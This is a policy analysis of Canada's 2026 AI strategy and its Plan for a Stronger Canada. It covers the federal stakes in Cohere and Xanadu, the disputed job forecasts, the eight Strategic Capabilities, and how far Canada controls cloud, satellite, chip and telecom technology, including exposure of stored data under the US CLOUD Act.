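The government promised to update privacy law, introduce online safety law and create a certification programme to help buyers identify trustworthy AI products, rather than revive the failed AI bill. Geist (2026) thought the government was justified in not copying the European Union's AI Act, given that the EU itself has had difficulty applying it, but criticised the lack of clear transparency requirements. He also approved of the government's support for open-source AI, which gives smaller organisations an alternative to a handful of proprietary systems.

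Taylor Owen, a member of the government's task force, wanted the protections in the strategy itself. He wrote that this would have told Canadians that their safety and rights were "not adjacent to Canada's AI ambitions, but a core part of them" (quoted in Rieger, 2026, *Is Canada’s AI strategy a plan of action?*). The government then introduced an online safety bill, C-34, within about a week, and by July it had also tabled a privacy bill, C-36.

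### Keeping companies Canadian

The government wants a stake in the AI industry it supports, and the $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund allows it to lend to AI companies or take shares in them. Solomon said Canadian startups often cannot find a lead investor at home and Ottawa could play that role. He also admitted that a government is badly suited to venture capital, which tolerates many failures in exchange for one large success. The government also plans to be an early and reliable customer, so that companies have revenue and can cite it as a reference when they sell abroad.

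Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, is the most important company to this policy. It sells large language models to businesses and governments, and its main selling point is that customers can run its models on sensitive data in highly secure settings. The Government of Canada calls Cohere a frontier company, which is an overstatement if frontier AI means the most capable current models. Solomon says Canada is one of only four countries with a large language model, but this count omits countries such as South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, where organisations have also built them.

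The Canadian government signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere. Solomon credits a technology alliance with Germany for Cohere's merger with the German company Aleph Alpha. On the day it published the Plan, the government committed up to $1.6 billion for shares in Cohere, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). The maximum commitment is more than three times the size of the Tech Growth Fund.

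### Missing dates and missing jobs

The Canadian Press called the 50-page strategy "light on timelines and details" in CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy* (2026). Deschamps (2026) found in *Tech industry hopeful about AI strategy but longing for more details* that technology companies were more hopeful but also wanted to know how the programmes would work and when they would start. Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents Canadian technology companies, said the government had spread its priorities too broadly to give AI firms a clear path to global competitiveness. Experts cited by DLA Piper could not tell who in government was accountable for the results.

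Solomon replied that the government had published numerical goals so that Canadians could hold it to account. This fairly answers the charge that the strategy has no measures of success. It is less convincing on timing, because most of the goals are due in 2031 or 2034, after the next federal election, and there are few interim targets for judging progress before then.

The dispute over jobs was sharper because Solomon had promised in May that the strategy would consider AI's effects on the labour market (Global News, *Solomon says new federal AI strategy will analyze impact on jobs*). The government forecast that AI adoption would create 250,000 jobs by 2031 but gave no estimate of job losses. Signal49 Research, formerly the Conference Board of Canada, had projected in January that AI and automation could at first eliminate 550,000 jobs by 2030. Officials told reporters that they neither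 contested nor agreed with that projection and would monitor displacement (CP24, *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, 2026). Solomon called the document a "pro-worker job strategy" but, when pressed, acknowledged that AI can be disruptive and pointed to the spending on training.

In July he added that the 250,000 figure came from modelling based on OECD numbers and on adoption rates he considered "very attainable". This does not answer the objection. The officials had modelled a high-adoption scenario, and rapid adoption would also displace workers fastest. Without an estimate of job losses in the same scenario, it is unclear whether the government expects more jobs or fewer overall.

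A further promise of up to 90,000 "job opportunities" for young people needs similarly careful reading. Half would come through student work placements and Canada Summer Jobs, which provide experience but not usually a permanent position.

### Xanadu's quantum factory

Xanadu, a Toronto company, builds quantum computers that work with particles of light. Quantum computers use the behaviour of matter and light at very small scales to work on some problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a practical amount of time. Today's machines make too many errors for most uses, so companies are trying to build fault-tolerant ones that correct their own errors.

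On 28 August 2026 Solomon announced $195 million for Xanadu's $893 million expansion project, according to the Government of Canada (2026). The money comes from the tariff-relief Strategic Response Fund and covers about 22 per cent of the project, according to The Quantum Insider's *Canada Invests CAD $195 Million in Xanadu for Quantum Manufacturing*. It is the entire federal share of the public support outlined in March, which totals up to $390 million. The government calls the money an investment and Xanadu calls it funding, but neither term makes clear whether the company must repay it or give the government shares in return.

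The plant will occupy a former soup factory in Toronto. Hemmadi (2026), in *Xanadu gets $195M from federal government to build a quantum computer factory*, describes it as a larger version of a packaging and assembly facility that Xanadu had built for $10 million. Workers will combine light-based chips with other components, test them on the wafer (the disc on which manufacturers make many chips at once), package them, and assemble them into modules for quantum computers. The government says nobody yet does this on an industrial scale for fault-tolerant machines.

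The government expects 275 jobs, as well as partnerships with Canadian research institutions and smaller companies, according to Pulse 2.0's *Government Of Canada Invests $195 Million In Xanadu Quantum Technologies*. That is about $700,000 of federal money per job, so the case for the plant depends on keeping a possible future industry in Canada. Ottawa's Canadian Quantum Champions Program also supports rival designs with smaller sums, offering up to $23 million each to Xanadu, Anyon Systems, Photonic and Nord Quantique, according to the University of Toronto's *Startup Xanadu among four quantum computing companies to receive federal support*.

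### Sovereign AI for the navy

In the June strategy, the government said its spending on priority industries would favour technology with both civilian and military uses. A small naval project announced on 6 October 2026 gives an idea of what this can mean. Thales, a French defence company, said its Canadian subsidiary would work with Cohere to supply "sovereign AI technologies" to the Royal Canadian Navy. The work falls under an existing contract to maintain the navy's Arctic patrol vessels and its new supply ships.

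The system is meant to streamline maintenance and keep more ships ready for sea. The announced work does not include choosing targets or directing battles. Maintenance is a serious problem for a navy with so few working ships, and a sensible place to start because records of which ships are out of service, and why, would interest an adversary. Cohere's ability to work with sensitive data therefore matters more here than having the most capable model.

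### Who owns what the money builds

Some programmes are meant to build Canadian-owned capacity, most clearly the public supercomputer, but also the Tech Growth Fund, the 80 per cent compute subsidy and the quantum programmes. Canadian ownership is rarely complete, however. Canada relies on foreign factories for advanced AI chips, so even a publicly owned supercomputer will depend on imports. Foreign investors can buy shares in the quantum computing company Xanadu, which trades on NASDAQ as well as in Toronto.

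Other money supports **foreign-owned capacity on Canadian soil**. The 50 per cent tier of the Compute Access Fund does this whenever a firm rents from a foreign company's data centre in Canada. In December 2024, in an early award under the AI Compute Challenge, the government promised the Canadian AI company Cohere up to $240 million to buy computing power from a new data centre in Canada. The award helped Cohere grow, but an American company, CoreWeave, was to operate the data centre. The proposed 850 megawatts could be under Canadian or foreign control, depending on who owns and runs the data centres.

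The 2017 strategy, the research chairs, the three institutes and the AI Safety Institute mainly support research. Canada has done this the longest and with the most success, but research is also the hardest asset to keep. Friesen estimates that Canadian AI workers earn 25 to 35 per cent more when they take American jobs. The government plans to expand the research chairs to nearly 200, but this will not change what American companies offer the students those professors train.

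The funding for AI adoption fits none of these groups. An Ontario manufacturer counts towards the 60 per cent target whether it buys an American AI system or one from Cohere. If most firms choose American systems, Canada could meet its adoption target while becoming more dependent on foreign technology.

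## What The Plan for a Stronger Canada says

Carney launched the Plan from Montreal, where he was hosting a summit with the European Union. "It's not enough to fuel, feed and defend ourselves," he said, as Trinh (2026) reported in *New national security strategy calls for worst-case scenario preparations including ‘war’*. He argued that sovereignty now also depended on reliable supplies of AI, computer chips, vaccines and critical minerals, and on payment systems, satellite communications and clean energy technology.

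The Plan is 13 pages long, and much of it describes work that had already begun. The government wrote in the accompanying release, *Prime Minister Carney launches The Plan for a Stronger Canada* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), that the same principles had guided its foreign and domestic policy for a year and a half. Da Mota agreed, calling the Plan "an articulation of ongoing policy, not a pivot". The Defence Industrial Strategy was by then eight months old and the AI strategy almost five. The main changes are that every department now works from one list of priorities and that five more detailed policies are to follow, on economic security, foreign affairs, defence, public safety and intelligence.

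### The Prime Minister's message

In a one-page message at the front, Carney writes that Canadians long believed their geography, their ties to other countries and international rules could substitute for a national capacity to defend themselves. He calls that belief "no longer tenable". It had been reasonable because oceans and ice kept enemies at a distance, the American alliance provided protection, the American market provided income, and international rules gave a mid-sized country some recourse against larger ones. Senator Dandurand expressed an early version of this belief in 1924 when he called Canada a "fireproof house".

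Carney breaks most sharply with the 2004 policy when he says that deep integration with other countries has become a vulnerability. But his remedy includes "a dense web of trading relationships", which is also integration. The two statements are consistent if the danger is relying too much on one partner, since a dozen modest partners are less able to coerce Canada than one very large one. Carney does not quite say this, and new partners will create new dependencies.

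Lloyd Axworthy, a former foreign minister, read the message as a dismissal of international institutions. In *Fortress Canada is Not Security Policy*, Axworthy (2026) objects that the government prepares for war and says nothing about preventing it. This criticism goes too far, because Carney claims that rules cannot replace national capacity, and a person can believe that and still want the rules. The government also writes that diplomacy helps keep the world peaceful, and it promises to work with Indo-Pacific countries that respect international law.

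Axworthy's criticism of the Plan's omissions is stronger. He found no mention of arms control, peacekeeping or the United Nations. He also pointed out that Canada had signed a declaration on strengthening the UN in September and defended the International Criminal Court against American sanctions in October. The government could have mentioned these actions in its security strategy, and officials who take their priorities from the Plan will notice the omission.

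### Five national interests

The main text opens by listing the dangers Canada must withstand: great power rivalries, authoritarian aggression, frontier AI, climate change and pandemics. Terrorism, which came first among the eight threats in the 2004 policy, is not on this list. It appears later, under public safety, as violent extremism.

The Privy Council Office then sets out the national interests that are to guide the government:

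1. **Canadian sovereignty**, "first, and above all". The government says it will act when someone threatens it.
2. **A prosperous, inclusive and innovative economy**, which it treats as a route to strategic autonomy and national resilience.
3. **A "cooperative, clear-eyed" relationship with the United States.**
4. **Stability and security abroad**, through a wider range of partners and with particular attention to the Arctic and the Americas, Europe and the Indo-Pacific.
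5. **A values-based society.** The government will help Canadians defend their freedoms of religion, expression and assembly against foreign states, new forms of radicalisation and organised crime.

Carney's government puts the country's control over its own affairs ahead of the physical safety of Canadians, which it leaves mostly to a later chapter. Martin's government had put protecting Canadians at home and abroad first. The 2004 interests were also partly meant to reassure Washington. In 2026 Canada asks Washington for "mutual respect" in return.

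Sovereignty is the only interest with an explicit rank. In principle, it takes priority when interests conflict, as they will whenever the cheapest supplier is foreign. The government does not indicate how much prosperity it would give up for sovereignty.

### "Up to and including war"

After listing the interests, the plan makes three short commitments. The government will be open with Canadians about how serious the threats are. It will prepare for "all contingencies up to and including war", as well as other extreme emergencies. It will also work through variable geometry coalitions, which are groups of countries that differ from issue to issue.

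The second undertaking made headlines, partly because of its timing. Carney had recently told *The New York Times* that he had studied the "extreme tail risk", a very unlikely event with grave consequences, of American military action against Canada. According to Trinh, Wesley Wark understood why readers would recall that interview but thought the line more likely concerned a war overseas. He took it as confirmation that Canada, like its NATO partners, takes seriously the possibility of a war caused by Russian aggression. Canada has more than 2,000 military personnel in Latvia, which borders Russia. Wark said such a war could be conventional or hybrid, combining military force with cyberattacks, disinformation and economic pressure.

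His reading fits the context. The line appears next to a promise to inform the public, and a senior official told reporters that it was "high time" for Canadian businesses and academics to know more about external threats. But the government names no enemy, and "all contingencies" could include any of them, so the wording alone can't settle whether he is right. A hospital or a power company also can't tell from it what to prepare for first.

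### Eight Strategic Capabilities

Strategic Capabilities are the government's name for what Canada must build or secure in sectors it considers critical. There are eight:

1. Emerging technologies, which a footnote explains as including cloud and AI compute, quantum computing, space-based communications and navigation, semiconductors and telecommunications
2. Critical minerals
3. Defence
4. Energy
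5. Transport
6. Medicines and biotechnology
7. Food security
8. Payments, settlement, and investment

Settlement, the last entry, is the final transfer of money or securities between financial institutions after a transaction. Most Canadian credit cards run on the networks of two American companies, Visa and Mastercard, so a dispute with the United States could in theory affect card purchases in stores.

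Lagassé (2026), in *Defence in the National Security Plan*, describes the eight as areas where Canada already has strengths, or where it is exposed to shocks and to weaponised interdependence. These two reasons call for different policies. Canada has plenty of energy, minerals and food, so the task is to produce more, move it to port and find new buyers. It makes few advanced semiconductors, so it has to keep others from cutting off the supply. Because a single heading covers both, a minister could satisfy it by expanding a mine without reducing the dependence on foreign chips.

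The government writes that protecting and building these capabilities "will drive our decision making at home and abroad". This is the overreach that the University of Ottawa task force had warned about. Carney calls for "clear priorities and unprecedented focus" in his message, but the eight sectors cover a large part of the economy, and the words "beginning with" leave room for more. The sectors are numbered as if ranked, though the government does not call the list a ranking. A cabinet that could fund only one of a vaccine plant and a data centre could not use the list to choose between them.

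The limits of the list are also unclear. Carney's message names advanced manufacturing as part of the "bedrock" of Canada's relationships with other countries, yet it is not one of the eight sectors. Neither is steel, despite the American tariffs on it. A steelmaker could still reasonably argue that it supplies the defence, energy and transportation sectors. Many industries can make similar arguments, and there is no published test for rejecting them until the economic security policy appears.

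### When to build and when to partner

Under the plan, Canada will build these capabilities at home where it can and otherwise work with "reliable allies". The government expects these partnerships to add strength where the partners' capabilities are complementary and scale where they overlap.

Capabilities are complementary when they are different parts of one product, as with the GlobalEye surveillance aircraft, which neither Saab nor Bombardier makes alone. They overlap when they are two versions of the same thing. Cohere and Aleph Alpha both developed language models before they merged, and together they can spread the enormous cost of that work over more customers and engineers.

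Overlapping and complementary partnerships carry different risks, which the government does not discuss. Each country in an overlapping partnership still knows how to do the job if the partnership breaks down, though on a smaller scale, while the collapse of a complementary one leaves Canada with half a system. Canada therefore needs more confidence in a partner that supplies what it lacks. The government gives no criteria for deciding which allies are reliable, though for most of the past century the United States would have been the obvious choice.

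Da Mota sees a resemblance between the Plan's rule and Build-Partner-Buy, as does Lauren Dobson-Hughes, who writes on international development, in *Putting up the Walls of National Security* (2026). The two are similar, but the Plan's rule has no "buy" step. For the eight sectors, the government states no conditions on foreign purchases like those in the Defence Industrial Strategy, although Canada will keep buying foreign chips, medicines and software.

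The government's wording elsewhere allows for such purchases. The government writes that Canada must have "access" to secure telecommunications and data storage, and "reliable access" to vaccines and semiconductors. A country can have access to something it neither owns nor makes, as long as the supplier cooperates. Building at home is much harder and more expensive. The document doesn't specify which goal applies to a given technology. This is perhaps the most important question it leaves open, because the answer determines whether Canada must make the technology itself or can rely on a contract to buy it.

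### How the foundations support the capabilities

The five foundations are economic security, foreign policy, defence policy, public safety and intelligence. These are the fields of government policy through which Canada intends to get and protect the capabilities it should have, and each will have its own follow-on policy.

Defence is on both lists. Lagassé explains this by separating the defence industry from the armed forces. As a capability, defence means an industrial base that can equip the forces with less outside help. As a foundation, it means the missions the government assigns to those forces. If defence were listed only as a foundation, other departments could leave arms factories to National Defence. Lagassé argues that also listing it as a Strategic Capability gives the departments responsible for procurement, industry and foreign affairs clear direction to help build the industry.

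The government calls the foundations "mutually reinforcing". Economic strength gives Canada more room to act, diplomacy keeps markets open, and defence spending supports industry and gives diplomats more influence. Public safety protects the institutions that prosperity depends on, and intelligence supports all the other foundations.

Dobson-Hughes sees more of a hierarchy, in which the other four are to some extent means of achieving autonomy, resilience and economic security. She is plainly right about foreign policy. The release gives foreign policy's "primary goal" as supporting strategic autonomy and resilience through cooperation on the Strategic Capabilities, and she reports that foreign aid is to serve national interests more directly. Defence is a mixed case, because the forces' central mission is to defend Canada and its interests, but the government also values military spending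 for its effect on industry. Her reading fits public safety least well, because people want safe streets regardless of any economic benefit.

### Economic security

The government says its plan begins "deliberately" with economic security. In the 2004 policy, the first of the six areas was intelligence.

The Plan for a Stronger Canada gives a defensive and a deterrent reason for putting economic security first. The defensive reason is that economic security gives Canada "more freedom to act". A country with a second source of vaccines, or with its own data centres, can refuse a foreign demand without losing access to them. The deterrent reason is that it "raises the cost of acting against us". If other countries rely on Canadian minerals, energy or food, a government that wants to punish Canada must consider what it would lose. The plan says that "Canada has what the world wants" and that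 delivering it will make the country a "strategically important player in the global economy".

Deterrence of this kind works only when the customer cannot easily go elsewhere. In the canola dispute with China, Canadian farmers were more dependent on the trade than the buyer was. Critical minerals look more promising, because Canada produces most of those NATO needs and its allies want suppliers other than China. But the advantage depends on whether Canada can refine the minerals itself or must send the ore abroad for processing.

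Da Mota recommends concentrating on areas of existing strength, where Canada could create "chokepoints and levers" that improve its position with allies. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that only a few companies or countries can perform, so whoever controls it can hold up everyone else. This makes sense as a bargaining position, but if Canada used such a lever often, its partners would start looking for alternatives, much as Canada is now doing with the United States.

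Under economic security, the release lists four kinds of government work: transforming strategic industries with "historic investments", securing supply chains, making the most of Canada's energy security, and investing in innovation. The passage describes this work in the present tense and names no fund, law or target. The Strategic Response Fund and the Buy Canadian rules for federal purchasing would fit the description well, but the passage mentions neither. Both predate the Plan, so neither is a new commitment.

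The government has therefore committed itself to an order of priorities and a further policy. That policy will have to address how much more Canada should pay for a domestic supplier, a question the Defence Industrial Strategy left to a procurement agency. The question is harder outside defence. The military is one customer, and the government pays its bills. In food, medicines or payments, millions of households and businesses would bear the extra cost, and most of them have never agreed to pay more for the sake of sovereignty.

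### Public safety

The threats under this heading are foreign interference, espionage, violent extremism and transnational organised crime, according to Xinhua's summary of the release. Foreign interference means covert, deceptive or threatening activity by another state, such as intimidating emigrants who criticise it. The government also promises secure borders and better emergency management.

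Emergency management is less prominent in the Plan than in the 2004 policy, which Martin's government built around it. The Plan mentions emergencies in the same sentence as crime and foreign interference. Pandemic preparation now appears mostly in the list of capabilities, as a matter of having vaccines and a pharmaceutical industry. This corrects one weakness of the 2004 policy, its neglect of suppliers, but the change would not be worthwhile if planning suffered as a result, because distributing vaccines takes planning too.

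The public safety agencies also have a role in the economic programme. If a foreign intelligence service steals quantum computing or AI research that Canada paid for, the public has subsidised a competitor. Companies and universities hold most of this knowledge, which may be why the official at the briefing singled out businesses and academics.

The most concrete promise, quoted in Eye on the Arctic's *Carney government’s national security strategy features focus on safeguarding economy* (2026), is that "Canadians should expect more frequent updates to Canada's national security legislative framework." The stated reason is the pace of new threats, and the late arrival of the foreign interference offences, in 2024, supports this to a degree. Officials gave no specifics about the coming changes. Frequent updates also carry a risk, because new security powers usually restrict someone's privacy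 or freedom, and it takes years of court cases and reviews to learn how agencies use them. A government that amends the law every year or two may be extending powers before anyone has examined their effects.

The federal government cannot do all of this alone, because the provinces are responsible for hospitals and much of policing and emergency response. It plans a meeting between the Prime Minister and the premiers on national security.

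### Intelligence

Intelligence is the last of the five, but the government expects it to "feed and strengthen every other effort". Reliable intelligence is also the first item on the government's list of what Canada needs to withstand global threats. Carney promises that Canada will collect "actionable" intelligence, meaning information specific and timely enough to act on. Xinhua reports a commitment to modernise intelligence capabilities so that the government can anticipate and counter new threats.

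An economic strategy changes what intelligence agencies need to find out. In 2004, analysts mostly looked for people planning violence. The Plan gives the government reason to also ask whether a supplier is about to restrict exports, or whether a foreign state is behind the purchase of a mining company. Answering those questions requires people who understand markets and technology. Agencies also need to share warnings with companies, which often lack the security clearance to receive them.

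The commitment with the clearest legal consequences is to strengthen defence intelligence. Lagassé takes this to mean that the military's intelligence organisation will receive additional powers in statute. It currently relies on the Crown prerogative over defence, which consists of powers the executive holds without an act of Parliament. He guesses that a new law would supplement the prerogative without fully replacing it, because legislating for all of defence intelligence would be very complicated. A statute would at least let Parliament debate the new powers and limit them.

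### Undefined terms and no money

The most common complaint about the Plan is that it commits the government to very little. Its main objectives are "strategic autonomy" and "national resilience," but it defines neither term and announces no funding.

Lagassé grants both points but still defends the document. He writes that the government kept it short on purpose and placed it above five other policies, so the two terms have to be adaptable to each field. On money, he writes, "That's why we have budgets and estimates." The estimates are the detailed spending requests a government puts to Parliament each year. He expects the follow-on policies to be more specific, and the defence policy to cover funding and equipment in far more detail.

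He is mostly right about money. Parliament approves spending through budgets and estimates, whatever a strategy contains. Canadian governments have put figures in such documents before, in 2004 and in the Defence Industrial Strategy, so no rule prevented it. But later governments let parts of the 2004 policy lapse despite its figure. Without figures, readers can't see the government's real priorities. If ministers had divided even a modest sum among the eight sectors, everyone could have seen which ones they considered urgent.

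His defence of the undefined terms is less convincing. The text comes close to a definition in the statement that its measures will let Canada "withstand shocks, adapt to the unexpected, make our own choices". That gives a general direction but is not specific enough to decide a hard case. One reader of Lagassé's newsletter applied it to the purchase of the American F-35 fighter. The government wants strategic autonomy, which counts against the purchase, but it also wants to be a "defence partner of choice" for the United States and NATO, which counts in favour. The reader concluded that the policy could support either decision.

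Leaving the definitions to five separate policies could also produce conflicting rules, because many systems belong to more than one field. Suppose a cloud company stores records for both the armed forces and a bank. The defence policy might require Canadian ownership, while the economic security policy might accept a foreign owner whose data centre is in Canada. The Plan is the only document that sits above both policies, so it should have set a common minimum. That minimum could be as brief as the one Da Mota offers, that a company with a foreign majority owner is not a Canadian partner. Da Mota praises the Plan's flexibility but wants firm principles underneath it that will outlast the present government. A definition in one department's policy is easier to change quietly than one in the national strategy.

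Another objection is that the government is acting too slowly. In *Canada has a new plan...for a plan for national security*, Gurski (2026), who spent more than three decades in Canadian intelligence, asks, "What good is a plan when action is needed now?" He compares the government to the revolutionaries in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*, who hold another meeting while their comrade awaits crucifixion. The comparison is unfair to the defence and technology programmes, where the government had signed contracts and created agencies well before October. It is fairer for public safety and intelligence, the fields Gurski knows best, where the government has promised new laws without saying what they will contain.

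## How far Canada controls the technologies the Plan names

Emerging technologies are the first of the eight Strategic Capabilities. The Privy Council Office defines them only in a footnote, which lists cloud and AI compute, quantum computing, space-based communications and navigation, semiconductors, and telecommunications. The list begins with "including", so other technologies may be added.

"Emerging" does not describe most of the group well. Telephone networks, satellites and computer chips are decades old, and only quantum computing has yet to be put to large-scale practical use. A better reason to group these technologies is that other sectors depend on them. Da Mota points out that all the capabilities in the Plan rely heavily on digital systems, many of them foreign. Canada's position varies widely from one technology to the next, and so does the damage it would suffer if a supplier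 cut it off.

### Cloud and AI compute

Cloud computing means renting storage and processing power in a data centre that someone else runs. Banks, hospitals and government departments keep email, records and payroll there. AI compute adds the specialised chips that AI models need.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google reportedly hold 85 per cent of Canada's public cloud market, according to codefor.ca's *The Digital Sovereignty Playbook*, a guide for government leaders. Ottawa unintentionally helped them gain that share. For years it has required departments to keep sensitive data in Canada. No Canadian cloud company could compete with these three, so the rule sent public money to their Canadian data centres.

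A customer that loses its cloud account loses everything in it at once. Backups elsewhere can save the data, but the software often runs only on the provider's platform, so a department might have all its files and still be unable to process a benefit claim. Moving the software in advance is expensive because some of these systems took years to build.

Canada has a low-emission grid and a cold climate that makes cooling data centres cheaper, and some Canadian companies are building them. Telus, one of the country's three big telephone companies, opened an AI data centre in Rimouski, Quebec, in 2025, using chips from the American company Nvidia.

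Access to those chips may also have shaped federal spending. *Canada's AI data centre push isn't about sovereignty* (Shannon, 2026) cites an internal document from the federal industry department about the $240 million award to Cohere. Shannon, who writes for a blog critical of data centre projects, thinks this document suggests that CoreWeave became the partner because its deal with Nvidia gave it "first access" to new chips. If he is right, officials accepted an American operator to get the chips sooner, which made sense for a company competing to train models but fit poorly with the programme's stated aim of upholding data sovereignty.

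### Quantum computing

Canada's position is probably strongest in quantum computing, where losing foreign suppliers would also matter least for now. Hospitals and banks would operate as usual if those suppliers stopped selling to Canada, but researchers would lose time on foreign machines, and builders of quantum computers would lose parts such as the ultra-cold refrigerators that several designs need. Bluefors of Finland leads the market for these refrigerators.

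The more immediate danger is that another country could build a quantum computer large enough to break the encryption that protects most online banking and government traffic. An adversary can record that traffic today and decrypt it later. Canada can protect itself without owning a quantum computer, because new encryption that resists these attacks runs on ordinary computers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has asked federal departments to convert their high-priority systems by the end of 2031 and the rest by 2035.

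Federal support for Xanadu and its Canadian rivals is therefore mostly a bet on a future industry. Da Mota counts quantum manufacturing among the strengths that could give Canada leverage over its partners. That leverage would depend on the companies staying in Canada. D-Wave, which started in British Columbia in 1999 and was selling quantum machines by 2011, now has its headquarters in the United States.

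### Satellites

Low-orbit satellites bring broadband to places without fibre or mobile towers, which make up most of Canada's land area. The American company SpaceX, led by Elon Musk, dominates this market through Starlink. Starlink has more than 500,000 Canadian users, according to Quintet (2026) in *Why Carney Says Canada Can’t Dump Starlink Overnight*. Rogers, another big telephone company, uses Starlink to carry customers' texts where its own towers don't reach. The federal government is also a growing customer, as Clarke (2026) reports in *Canadian Government’s Contract with Starlink Has Grown Tenfold*.

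Remote households, mines and clinics would lose their connection the same day if SpaceX cut off Canada, and many would have nothing comparable to switch to. According to Clarke, SpaceX has admitted to a milder measure in Ukraine, where it slowed access.

Carney had already told *The New York Times* in September that there was "no question" Canada would diversify away from Starlink, according to The Wire Report's *Carney says Canada will move on from Starlink satellites* (2026). In October, in a clip that Robertson (2026) posted on Substack, he said of Starlink that Canada did not want to be "reliant on one provider that puts Canadians at risk". The Plan extends the argument to data storage, which the government lists with space-based communications and secure telecommunications as something Canada must have access to.

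The satellite and cloud problems need different remedies. A second satellite network would end the reliance on one provider. The cloud market already has three large providers, but all are American, so a fourth American one would not help if the pressure came from the US government.

The second satellite network is to be Telesat's Lightspeed, backed by more than $5 billion in federal loans and contracts. In *Canada to 'Diversify' Away From Starlink, Says Mark Carney*, Quintet (2026) expects global service around early 2028 and notes that Telesat has American investors. Telesat has also booked 14 launches on SpaceX rockets, and it faces a December deadline on debt from its older satellites.

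Relying on SpaceX for launches is less serious than relying on it for service. SpaceX could delay the Lightspeed network, and could do so again when the satellites wear out, but it could not switch off a working network. A shortage of money is perhaps the more immediate threat to Lightspeed.

Carney also wants to pool satellites with Europe, which is planning its own network, IRIS². In an interview with *Politico* on 30 October, he said it was "not a good idea" to rely on a system that a billionaire could turn off. He conceded that Canada could not replace that kind of coverage overnight.

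The footnote also covers navigation, and Canada has no satellite navigation system of its own. The United States Space Force runs GPS and provides the signal free. Phone networks, electricity grids and stock exchanges also use GPS to synchronize their clocks, so a long outage would affect them as well as drivers. Most new phones can also receive signals from Europe's Galileo system, but older industrial equipment often cannot. Replacing the receivers in that equipment would cost far less than launching a Canadian satellite constellation.

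### Semiconductors

Semiconductors, or chips, are in almost everything electronic. Canada designs some chips, and IBM packages and tests others at a large plant in Bromont, Quebec. A foundry in Ottawa makes photonic chips, which work with light. Canada has no factory that can make the most advanced processors.

Hardly any country controls the production of the leading AI chips. Nvidia designs them in California, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them, mostly in Taiwan. The factories need machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can build. A Canadian factory would cost tens of billions of dollars and would still need ASML's machines.

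A chip embargo would harm Canada gradually, so the country would have time to respond, which it would not have if a foreign company shut down a cloud service. Chips already in Canada would keep running for years, though car plants and other manufacturers would run short of new ones within weeks or months, and planned data centres would stand empty. Over time, the remaining AI chips would fall so far behind those used abroad that Canadian companies would struggle to compete. Canada can stockpile chips, but AI chips lose their value quickly.

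In the Plan, the government asks for "reliable access" to semiconductors, which is the realistic goal for a country of Canada's size. Canada could best protect that access by making something the chip-producing countries need, most likely in chip packaging or photonics.

### Telecommunications

Canadian companies own most of the country's telephone and internet networks, partly because federal law limits foreign ownership of the largest carriers. Bell, Rogers and Telus dominate the market. They buy much of their equipment abroad, mainly from Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. Canada once had a large equipment maker of its own, Nortel, which filed for bankruptcy protection in 2009. In 2022 Ottawa announced that it would bar the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE from the newest networks, leaving carriers with fewer suppliers.

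Installed equipment would keep working if a supplier withdrew, but carriers would stop getting security updates and spare parts. Some internet traffic between Canadian cities also passes through the United States, where American agencies could intercept it.

The worst recent network failure began within Canada, when an error during an upgrade brought down the Rogers network for about a day on 8 July 2022. More than 12 million customers lost service, some could not reach emergency services, and debit payments failed across the country. Rogers, its owners and its regulator are all Canadian. National control would have made the cause easier to find, but it did not prevent the failure. Keeping service running would have required a second network that could take over.

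### What "control" can mean

Digital sovereignty is control over the data, software and machines a country depends on. People who argue about it often have different kinds of control in mind, and five questions separate them:

1. Where does the operator store the data?
2. Who owns the operator?
3. Whose courts can compel it to disclose the data?
4. Who can update the system or switch it off?
5. Who makes the chips and the AI model?

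Shared Services Canada, the agency that runs much of the federal government's computing, uses a shorter scheme, which Geist found in a briefing note for the minister (*The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*, 2026). The agency separates technological sovereignty (freedom to choose suppliers), operational sovereignty (running a service without foreign interference) and data sovereignty (keeping data under Canadian jurisdiction and control). The scheme is sound, but each category covers several of the questions above. For example, data can be stored in Canada, under Canadian jurisdiction, while an American court also has a claim on it.

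### The CLOUD Act

That claim usually rests on the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2018. In an earlier criminal investigation, American officials had a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, but Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that the warrant did not apply to data held abroad. Congress settled the dispute by requiring communications and cloud providers to disclose data they control, wherever they store it.

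To get the contents of an email or a file under the Act, investigators generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that the contents include evidence of a crime. Geist, who teaches law at the University of Ottawa, summarizes the remaining requirements as two tests. The company must have strong enough links to the United States for an American court to have jurisdiction over it, and the records must be in the company's "possession, custody, or control".

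Neither test concerns ownership. Hislop (2026), in *Canada's Data Isn't Sovereign If Trump Can Demand It*, warns that Ottawa's new guidelines leave data exposed in American-owned data centres in Canada. He is right, but a Canadian cloud company with American operations can also receive the same order as Amazon. Geist notes that Canada takes the same approach as the United States.

Under the CLOUD Act, the United States can sign agreements that let police in each country request data directly from companies in the other. Britain and Australia have such agreements, and Canada opened talks on one in 2022. An agreement would speed up Canadian criminal investigations and give American investigators more direct access to Canadian providers.

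Codefor.ca's guide also mentions the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which is probably the greater worry for a government. The Act covers intelligence gathering rather than ordinary crime, and a company that receives an order under it may be unable to tell its customer about the order.

### One department, two data centres

Suppose a federal department uses an AI model to summarise refugee claims. The files contain names, medical histories and accounts of persecution. The department first runs a leading American model in an American-owned data centre in Montreal. It then moves the work to a Canadian-owned data centre across town and switches to a model it can install there itself.

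| | American-owned data centre | Canadian-owned data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the data | Montreal | Montreal |
| Owner of the operator | American company | Canadian company |
| Courts that can compel disclosure | Canadian and American | Canadian, and American if the operator has enough US links |
| Power to update or switch off | American operator and model developer | Canadian operator and the department; foreign suppliers for some updates |
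| Chips and model | Nvidia chips, American model | Nvidia chips, Canadian model or one that anyone may download |

Data location is a weak test of Canadian control because the data can be in the same place whether or not Canada controls the technology. Storing data in Canada does ensure that Canadian privacy law applies and that Canadian officials can physically reach the machines.

The new owner could stop being Canadian if its shareholders sell to a foreign buyer. Ottawa can review such a sale and block it on national security grounds, but a department that cared about ownership would also want the right to end its contract if the sale went through.

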